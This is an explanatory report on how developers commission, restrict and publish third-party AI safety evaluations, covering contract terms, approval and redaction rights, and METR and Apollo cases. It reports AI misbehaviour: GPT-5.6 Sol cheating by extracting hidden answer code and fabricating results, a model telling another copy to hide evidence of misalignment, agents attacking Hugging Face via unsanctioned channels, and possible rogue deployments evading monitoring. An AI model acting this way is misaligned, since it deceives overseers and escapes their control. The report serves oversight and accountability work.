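# How commissioned third-party safety evaluations of AI systems are used, withheld or followed up

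## What a commissioned safety evaluation is and who receives its findings

A commissioned safety evaluation is a test of an AI model, or a review of the evidence about its safety, that an outside organisation (the evaluator) carries out by agreement with the company that built the model (the developer). Its findings are whatever the evaluator reports, including measurements, judgements and recommendations. The evaluator may or may not be paid. The agreement gives the evaluator access that the public lacks, such as access to a model some weeks before its release, and usually requires confidentiality in exchange. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that developers and evaluators were still negotiating in October 2026 over who decides what the public gets to read.

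Developers run most safety tests themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, describes the usual internal process in two stages. First, staff test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, such as being able to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it has, they then add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A commissioned evaluation can inform either stage.

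Outsiders can also study a public model without asking anyone. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI agents can do on their own, distinguishes the two kinds of work on its website. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve are labeled "Partnership". The other three, which cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, are labeled "No company involvement", and METR had no developer to consult before publishing them. Partnership testing can take place after a model's release. METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, assessed OpenAI's GPT-4o after the text version was on the market.

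The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of outside evaluations. The first is confirmation, in which the evaluator checks the developer's own work by re-running tests, asking whether they measure what they are meant to measure, or examining whether the results support the safety conclusion. The second is robustness, in which the evaluator uses its own methods, which may include deliberate attacks on the model's safeguards. The third is supplementation, in which outside specialists design tests for the developer's internal use because the developer lacks expertise in a field such as virology. The function affects the kind of finding produced, since confirmation can end with the evaluator contradicting the developer, while supplementation may produce nothing meant for outside readers.

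The Forum's account comes from the industry itself. The Forum says that outside assessments complement internal processes but do not replace them, and that developers choose the timing and depth of these assessments. It leaves protocols for sharing the findings to future work.

### The early pilots

In early 2023 METR, then a team called ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people therefore took METR for an auditor, but in 2024 it publicly clarified that it had audited neither model. The work was done as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform deployment decisions.

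METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks), and OpenAI had given it several early versions but not the final one, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. Even a flawless test would have measured a somewhat different model from the one OpenAI released.

By 2025, outside assessors had better access to AI models. OpenAI wrote in response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final launch candidates. Assessors' rights to publish their findings and to influence decisions have improved more slowly.

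### Forms of evaluation

The most familiar form of commissioned evaluation is independent testing before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the text in which it reasons before answering. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. The model cheated too often for METR to settle on a single estimate. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

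METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. It still judged that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, which sets out the safeguards required for different capabilities. METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its independent conclusion depended partly on the developer's own data.

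A methodology review makes more sense when a test is too expensive for an outsider to repeat. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. OpenAI trained it towards misuse to estimate how much biological or cyber capability a malicious actor could get out of it. Over several weeks, outside reviewers, including METR, read the outputs and the details of the method and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of the recommendations and explained why it rejected the rest.

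In expert probing, specialists use the model on problems from their own field and report what they think of it. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to work through biological scenarios they had devised themselves, using a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. These scores are informed opinions, and they cover things that a fixed set of questions misses. OpenAI distinguishes expert probing from red teaming, which it defines as stress-testing particular safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum counts red teaming as third-party assessment too, so a developer's count of outside evaluations may or may not include it.

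Some evaluations review a risk report, a document in which the developer argues how much risk its models pose. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, in which Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare the public argument with the full one. A reviewer may reject the developer's argument, as METR (2026) did with the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report.

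In the newest form of commissioned evaluation, evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. A month later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment.

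The argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that a test of the finished model comes too late and covers too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do harm while the company uses it internally, long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the procedures around a model, including whether the company monitors every deployment.

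"Embedded" does not yet have a fixed meaning. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Evaluators can also get deep access without being called embedded. METR spent about eleven weeks that autumn analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff about the pace of its research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), described that project as separate from the embedded evaluators.

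### The evaluators and who pays them

OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either direct payment, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. It says that no payment depends on the result and that some assessors decline the money, but it does not name those who do. Such fees remove the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but an evaluator that hopes for a second contract still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

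METR's finances are the easiest to follow of any evaluator's. It takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations and relies on donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on methods. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

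METR accepts model access and large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was not immune from conflicting incentives and that it would accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR has since ruled out donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

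An evaluator that relies on donors instead of company fees still depends on companies for access to their unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR needs strong working relationships with companies. This need affected the design of the exercise, and METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

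Apollo Research specialises in testing models for scheming, which means covertly working against the developer in pursuit of unintended goals. It also markets a monitoring product, Watcher. SecureBio is a biosafety nonprofit, and OpenAI used its Virology Capabilities Test for GPT-5. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI does not say who declines its offer of payment, so it is unclear from its account whether these three accept it.

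The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are taxpayer-funded government bodies that test models in partnership with developers. Anthropic recently named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* described evaluators as mostly nonprofits and quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who doubted that the field has a viable business model.

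### The path of a finding

Only a few people know of a finding at first. METR (2026) limits information about unreleased models, including the developer's identity, to the researchers on the project, who use codenames. Some observations stay with the evaluator. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR left out certain unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Omitting such claims is ordinary editorial judgement, but the wish to preserve a relationship was also a factor.

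The developer's safety staff usually receive the findings next. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before METR released its public report. Outsiders know little about this exchange. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said the details missing from the public version after OpenAI's review included some context around the interim report, but that no redaction affected METR's conclusions or tone.

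For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company could then still withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. As a result, only the evaluator and the developer may ever know that a finding exists.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that outside results inform its review of a model. That wording leaves OpenAI free to disagree with a finding and release the model anyway, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the finding had changed the decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on such decisions.

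OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by CAISI and the UK institute with concrete improvements to its systems. For gpt-oss, METR published its own account of the recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, so readers can compare it with OpenAI's account.

When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, which describes the developer's tests and safeguards and may summarise what outside evaluators found. OpenAI promises to include such summaries "where possible and relevant", and it decides what is relevant. The developer's account sometimes matches the evaluator's. R&D World noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledged cheating and fabricated research results, and METR had encountered the same cheating. A reader who has only the system card cannot tell what the developer left out.

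The evaluator's own report can fill that gap if the contract allows it. OpenAI's standard terms require evaluators to get its approval before publishing. For GPT-5.6, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its report only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions after the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic requires SecureBio, but not METR's embedded team, to get permission before publishing.

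Regulators are the last to receive findings, and often they get only what is public. When CAISI or the UK institute does the testing, a government body has the findings from the start. But a private evaluator bound by a non-disclosure agreement needs the developer's consent, or a law that compels disclosure, to share confidential results with an official who might act on them.

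## Contracts that require the developer's approval to publish

Some evaluators can publish only with the developer's written approval. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators, from which readers can infer which findings OpenAI could block and for how long.

The excerpts appear to come from more than one agreement. Two call the evaluator the "Supplier" and refer to services it performs for OpenAI. Another refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", and its exemptions are more generous. OpenAI did not say which evaluators had signed which terms. An evaluator may have signed only one set, so the two are best read separately.

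### The supplier terms

The supplier terms begin by allowing the evaluator to use its work product for research, academic publication and education. The evaluator either keeps this right or OpenAI licenses it back to the evaluator. A licence back implies that OpenAI owns the results under some agreements.

The permission covers only non-commercial use, which must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without its prior consent. The evaluator must also submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before any publication or disclosure. On its face, this requirement applies even to a paper with nothing confidential in it, and "disclosure" could include a private briefing.

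Confidential information includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. A result can therefore leave this category when OpenAI releases the model.

However, the definition treats each version and snapshot (a saved copy of a model at one point in its training) separately. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025, it received one snapshot on 4 November and another three days later. OpenAI then told METR to treat the later one as final. If OpenAI never releases the earlier snapshot, results from it still count as non-public. METR's report included some of them, such as the snapshot's attempts at two long programming tasks, but METR needed OpenAI's approval for the report.

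The other supplier excerpt is broader still. It covers any information about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the evaluator obtains through the work, all of the evaluator's work product, and the terms of the agreement. It exempts information that is already public or that the evaluator already had or properly received from someone else. The evaluator may use the covered information only to perform its services for OpenAI.

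Under these terms, the evaluator's own analysis counts as OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator needs permission to tell readers what it agreed to. The published excerpts set no end date for these restrictions, but the full agreements, which OpenAI did not publish, may contain one.

### The researcher terms

Under the researcher terms, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes care to protect. Details of a training method could easily qualify, but it is less clear that a test result could. The excerpt does not specify who decides what counts as a trade secret.

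A finding that comes out after two years will usually describe a model that few people still use, because models improve quickly. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about 2 hours 40 minutes in November 2025, and seven months later its most conservative estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours.

The researcher terms also exempt information in a non-commercial research publication if OpenAI approved it in writing or if it results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. They expressly exclude results from versions that OpenAI never released to the public. Another exemption covers information that the evaluator's staff developed independently, without access to the confidential material.

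Finally, the evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires. It must first make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and obtain confidential treatment, and it must let OpenAI take part in the proceedings, where OpenAI could object. The clause does not cover an evaluator that chooses to warn a regulator without being legally required to.

### Four findings under these terms

Suppose that in January an evaluator begins testing two versions of an unreleased OpenAI model, an early snapshot and a launch candidate. OpenAI discards the snapshot and releases the launch candidate in March. The evaluator wants to publish four findings in April.

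**The discarded snapshot tried to switch off its own monitoring.** OpenAI can block publication of this finding in April under either set of terms, because it never released the snapshot to the public. The supplier terms apparently let it do so indefinitely, while under the researcher terms the block ends after two years unless the finding contains a trade secret. When the two years start is open to argument, because they run from the disclosure of the information and the evaluator discovered this behaviour itself. The most natural starting point is the day in January when OpenAI gave the evaluator access.

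**The launch candidate wrote working attack software in a test before release.** The model is public by April, but OpenAI can still block publication of this finding. The supplier terms require its approval for every publication and also make the evaluator's work product confidential. Here too, the terms state no end date for these restrictions.

The researcher terms seem to allow the finding to be published without approval from March, when the tested version becomes generally available. METR interprets its own position this way, writing that it could freely publish the parts of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation that depended only on access that was public by then. But OpenAI said in its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that results from before deployment need prior approval. If OpenAI's stricter reading is right, it can block the finding after release,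 for up to two years under the researcher terms, but if METR is right, it cannot.

**The evaluator repeats the attack test in April through an ordinary customer account.** OpenAI cannot block this result under the researcher terms. In its survey answers, OpenAI also says evaluators may publish without approval when they test the deployed model independently. Under the supplier terms, the evaluator needs OpenAI's approval to publish if the repeat test counts as part of the commissioned work, with no stated time limit. If it does not count, OpenAI might still object that the evaluator used confidential knowledge to choose the test.

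Evaluators often cannot repeat a test with only customer access. Customers get the model with its safeguards on and without its raw chain of thought, so an evaluator cannot reproduce a finding that relied on a version without safeguards or on reading the model's reasoning.

The evaluator concludes from internal incident logs that OpenAI's monitoring would probably miss a deceptive model. The logs are information about the company, so they remain private even after the release in March. OpenAI can block the conclusion indefinitely under the supplier terms, and for at least two years under the researcher terms. The evaluator could publish any reasoning that rests on public facts, but would have to leave out any conclusion that depends on the logs.

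This last finding is the hardest to get approved for publication and may also be the most useful. Judgements about risk increasingly depend on how a company trains, monitors and uses its models, and outsiders cannot observe this themselves.

### How OpenAI has used its approval right

OpenAI seems to have made little use of its approval power over METR, at least in the cases METR has described. METR attached a note on independence to its reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. The notes on the two later models are almost identical. In both cases, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, but METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR reported that it had changed no conclusions in either case.

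METR made the same statement about its conclusions in the GPT-5 report. Sato, the METR employee who discussed that report online, listed what the public version lacked:

- further details and specific wording from the "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context around METR's interim report to OpenAI.

The checklist, a set of questions to OpenAI about the model and the company, matters most. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. Removing the checklist's wording did not change METR's conclusion, but it made it harder for readers to judge part of the basis for it.

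METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows the same difficulty in more detail. It includes a table summarising OpenAI's assurances, such as that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the company knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

One entry in the table contains no assurance and records only that OpenAI shared confidential information with METR. METR was trying to put an upper limit on what OpenAI's agents could do six months later. It projected a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similar models internally for 60 days before release. METR then adopted a more cautious limit of 20 hours, and the confidential information helped persuade it that this limit was justified.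 Readers can follow the projection but cannot check how well the confidential information supports the 20-hour limit.

The time available for review was also short. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, ten days after it first got access. OpenAI had warned METR only two days earlier that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests.

The best evidence of OpenAI's restraint in using its approval right is the material it let METR publish about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported detecting more cheating by this model than by any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. It also described incidents that OpenAI had told it about and could probably have kept secret, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

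Still, none of the three reports was a hard test of the approval right, because METR concluded each time that the model did not pose the severe risks it had examined. METR was even reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch something worse. In the cases METR has made public, OpenAI has not yet had to decide whether to approve a report saying that a model was too dangerous to release.

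The purpose of OpenAI's review is also somewhat unclear. METR understood it as a check for confidential material, but OpenAI wrote in a November 2025 post that it reviews and approves publications for "both confidentiality and factual accuracy". A check for accuracy can catch real mistakes, but it also gives the developer a reason to contest a conclusion. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and a developer could easily present disagreement with such a choice as a factual correction.

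METR also has its own confidentiality policy, dated February 2026, which sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on AI companies. They may make specific comparisons, such as that one company's model did better than another's on autonomy tasks. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a certain capability.

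The policy also warns staff that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. These precautions help METR keep developers' trust. They also make it unlikely that METR's staff would informally tell outsiders if a developer blocked a report.

### How other developers' terms compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about their publication terms for its Winter 2025 index. The table below combines their answers with what the institute found in public documents. The institute published a newer edition of the index in July 2026.

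| Developer | Winter 2025 index | July 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction; Anthropic also summarises their findings | Same |
| OpenAI | No approval needed for independent tests of the deployed model; approval needed for pre-release results; OpenAI has the final say on system cards | Same, and some findings remain internal |
| Google DeepMind | Its own experts review evaluators' material and write the reports; no terms given for evaluators' own publications | It publishes its own summary and has the final say on the content |
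| Meta | No information | Outside testing took place; publication terms not specified |
| xAI | Evaluators may publish after company review or possible redaction | No outside testing specified |
| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish without approval after release | No outside testing commissioned before release |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No information | No information |
| Mistral | Not included | No information |

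The answers are less precise than contracts, since "Company review and possible redaction" could describe a developer that can only remove trade secrets or one that can refuse publication. Anthropic gave this answer in both editions, yet it held a veto over METR's May 2026 review of one of its risk reports.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most permissive answer in 2025 on evaluators' right to publish. It had named only one evaluator, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is subordinate to a government ministry. A right to publish means less if the evaluator has little reason to release findings that would embarrass the company. Z.ai commissioned no third-party testing of the newer model.

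No company in the 2026 survey chose the stronger option of committing in advance to reproduce an independently written report in the model card without redactions. OpenAI said that some findings remain internal because the evaluators prefer this, and gave government testing by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute as an example. An unpublished finding is therefore not proof that a developer blocked it.

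### The case for approval rights

Developers have good reasons to check a report before it is published. METR itself considers it valuable that developers can share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. Some details are also hazardous. A description of how a safeguard works can help people get around it, and a test of cyber or biological capability may contain dangerous material.

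In *Position*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe the conflict as a privacy problem, which arises when the evaluator requires information that the model's owner wants to keep private. For example, an evaluator may need to know how a model was trained, while the owner wants to hide this from competitors.

The problem is mutual if the evaluator also wants to hide something that the developer needs to know (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅). Evaluators usually want to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that saw them could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. But the developer wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the obvious way to check is to watch the tests, which would reveal the questions.

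An approval right solves only the developer's half of this problem, by letting it share secrets with an evaluator and still control what reaches the public. The evaluator's half, keeping its tests private from the developer, often goes unsolved. To read the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had to use a connection without "zero data retention", which meant that OpenAI could keep records of METR's inputs and the model's outputs. OpenAI says it offers zero data retention on request where feasible, and Google DeepMind says it does not log evaluators' tests at all. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify such promises.

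Evaluators accept one-sided terms because evaluations are mostly voluntary. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's conditions can decline the evaluation without penalty, and the evaluator then has no access and nothing to report.

Technology might eventually reduce the need for trust. Bucknall and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods and secure chips that would let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, though an early demonstration with such chips still required the owner to reveal the model's architecture. A simpler proposal is to give each model version an arbitrary identification number. This would help with contracts like OpenAI's, where it matters a great deal whether the company released the same version that was tested.

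Some people argue that evaluators should share more with developers. After an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they would rather give evaluators more access and information because this does less damage to the evaluators' independence, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

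The most practical argument for approval rights is that developers will show more to an evaluator whose publications they control. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the chains of thought of its monitoring models, none of which it had made public. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in mid-2026, they saw internal code and documents and gave the company a 61-page report. In return, they agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A thorough investigation can make a company safer even if little of it is published, provided the company acts on the findings.

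### Why an unused right still matters

A developer's right to block publication makes every published report less informative to the public, even if the developer never uses it. If an evaluator tests ten models, finds serious problems in two, and the developer blocks those two reports, readers see only eight reassuring ones. Together these give a false picture, even if each is accurate and free of interference. If the developer blocks nothing, readers who know about the veto still cannot rule out that other reports were blocked.

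A veto may also affect the draft itself, because an evaluator may soften a sentence that it expects the developer to dispute. The evaluator could then truthfully report that the review changed nothing. There is no evidence that METR did this in its reports on OpenAI's models, but its statement that it made no changes because of OpenAI's review doesn't rule it out.

The risk is greater for evaluators that depend on the developer for money. In its 2026 survey answers, OpenAI listed CAISI, the UK institute and METR as having no financial ties to, and no material commercial dependency on, the company. It left Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular off both lists, which suggests all three had some financial relationship with it.

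Even without a veto over publication, a developer can limit what an evaluator examines. Redwood Research and METR investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with that attack. Redwood Research noted that the agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were outside the agreement's scope.

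Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) similarly criticises the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November. OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which of its staff they may interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but these restrictions appear in OpenAI's and the evaluators' announcements.

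Trade secrets and hazardous details are much stronger reasons to remove particular passages than to let a developer block a whole report, and some recent agreements don't give the developer that power. Anthropic may request redactions from METR's embedded team only in narrow categories defined in advance, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

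## Agreements that allow publication subject to redaction

A redaction right lets a developer remove particular information from an evaluator's report, but the evaluator still decides whether to publish it. Suppose an evaluator concludes from internal incident logs that a developer's monitoring would probably miss a deceptive model. An approval right would let the developer block the report, whereas a redaction right would only let it remove what the logs contained, and the evaluator could still publish the conclusion.

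The difference shrinks if the contract lets the developer redact a great deal. A right to remove any non-public information might extend to the evaluator's conclusion, since a judgement based on secret logs reveals something about them. Much therefore depends on how the contract defines the information the developer may remove. It also matters whether the evaluator may tell readers about the redactions, because otherwise a heavily cut report can look complete.

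### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a redaction right with four companies at once in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the companies were progressing.

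METR assessed whole companies instead of individual models so that it could repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a product launch. Assessing companies also affects what METR can publish. Under OpenAI's researcher terms, some test results seem to become publishable once OpenAI releases the model. Information about how a company monitors its own agents isn't tied to a release, and METR needed permission to disclose it.

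METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent them a draft, explicitly only as a notice. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

This order gave METR's conclusions some protection. The companies had to decide which facts to withhold before they saw the public report, so they could not easily withhold a fact because they disliked a particular sentence, although the private reports presumably gave them a fair idea of what was coming. METR's main conclusion, which no company could veto, was that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge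 or permission. Because this conclusion was unwelcome, it was a better test of METR's freedom to publish than the reports on OpenAI's models, in which METR had found no severe risk.

However, the judgement covered the four companies together, so none of them had to defend itself alone. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. Customers and regulators would probably have found such comparisons useful.

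The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this a subjective judgement. At the top of the report, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

That assurance could be true even if the companies removed a lot. METR acknowledged that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without any note in the text. Suppose one of these details concerned an agent that got around a company's monitoring. If METR had other evidence that the monitoring was imperfect, its conclusion would still hold and its assurance would still be accurate. But a reader who wanted to know how that company's monitoring fails would not know that a relevant detail had been removed.

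METR considered the lack of an approval right in the pilot a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But it did not present the pilot as robust accountability, partly because a company could have left without public notice. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### METR's assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic

A developer with a redaction right can remove far more than the four companies seem to have removed in the pilot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest example.

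METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up research again, dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study, for which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

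METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Much of the public evidence for the estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

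The confidence interval does not include all the uncertainty, because it reflects only METR's chosen method of analysing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

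METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

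The same terms applied to METR's companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

These disclosures are more useful than the general assurance in the *Frontier Risk Report* because readers know that they are missing most of the best evidence and roughly where the gaps are. They can then put less weight on METR's conclusions.

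### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

METR wrote that it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. The evidence for this conclusion might include data on whether researchers were waiting for computing power, or whether new ideas were producing smaller gains than older ones. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). A reader who expects a chip shortage to slow Anthropic down therefore has no good way to check how METR weighed that possibility.

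Readers can better assess the benchmark estimate because METR published enough detail for them to dispute it. They can cite the 1.4 figure if they doubt the acceleration, or disregard the estimate if they distrust benchmarks.

Because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, weaker evidence makes up a larger share of what the public can see. For example, The Indian Express describes informal Slack polls and interviews with staff. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. Such self-reports are a poor measure of how fast research is advancing. A reader who judged METR's conclusion by this evidence might think it better or worse supported than it is by the full evidence.

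METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it considers ideal for such an important question. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to fit the evidence together. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints the passage in German.

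Readers' reliance on METR is more troubling because the redacted data is ambiguous. Two honest and competent evaluators could interpret it differently, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had drawn the same distinction six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepted that outside scientists generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argued that they should not have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. Cotra argued instead for "evidence transparency", which would let outside scientists read the evidence and form their own views.

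Cotra argues that nobody yet has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this risk are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should spend less effort on certifying companies' claims and more on producing concrete evidence, much as scientists do.

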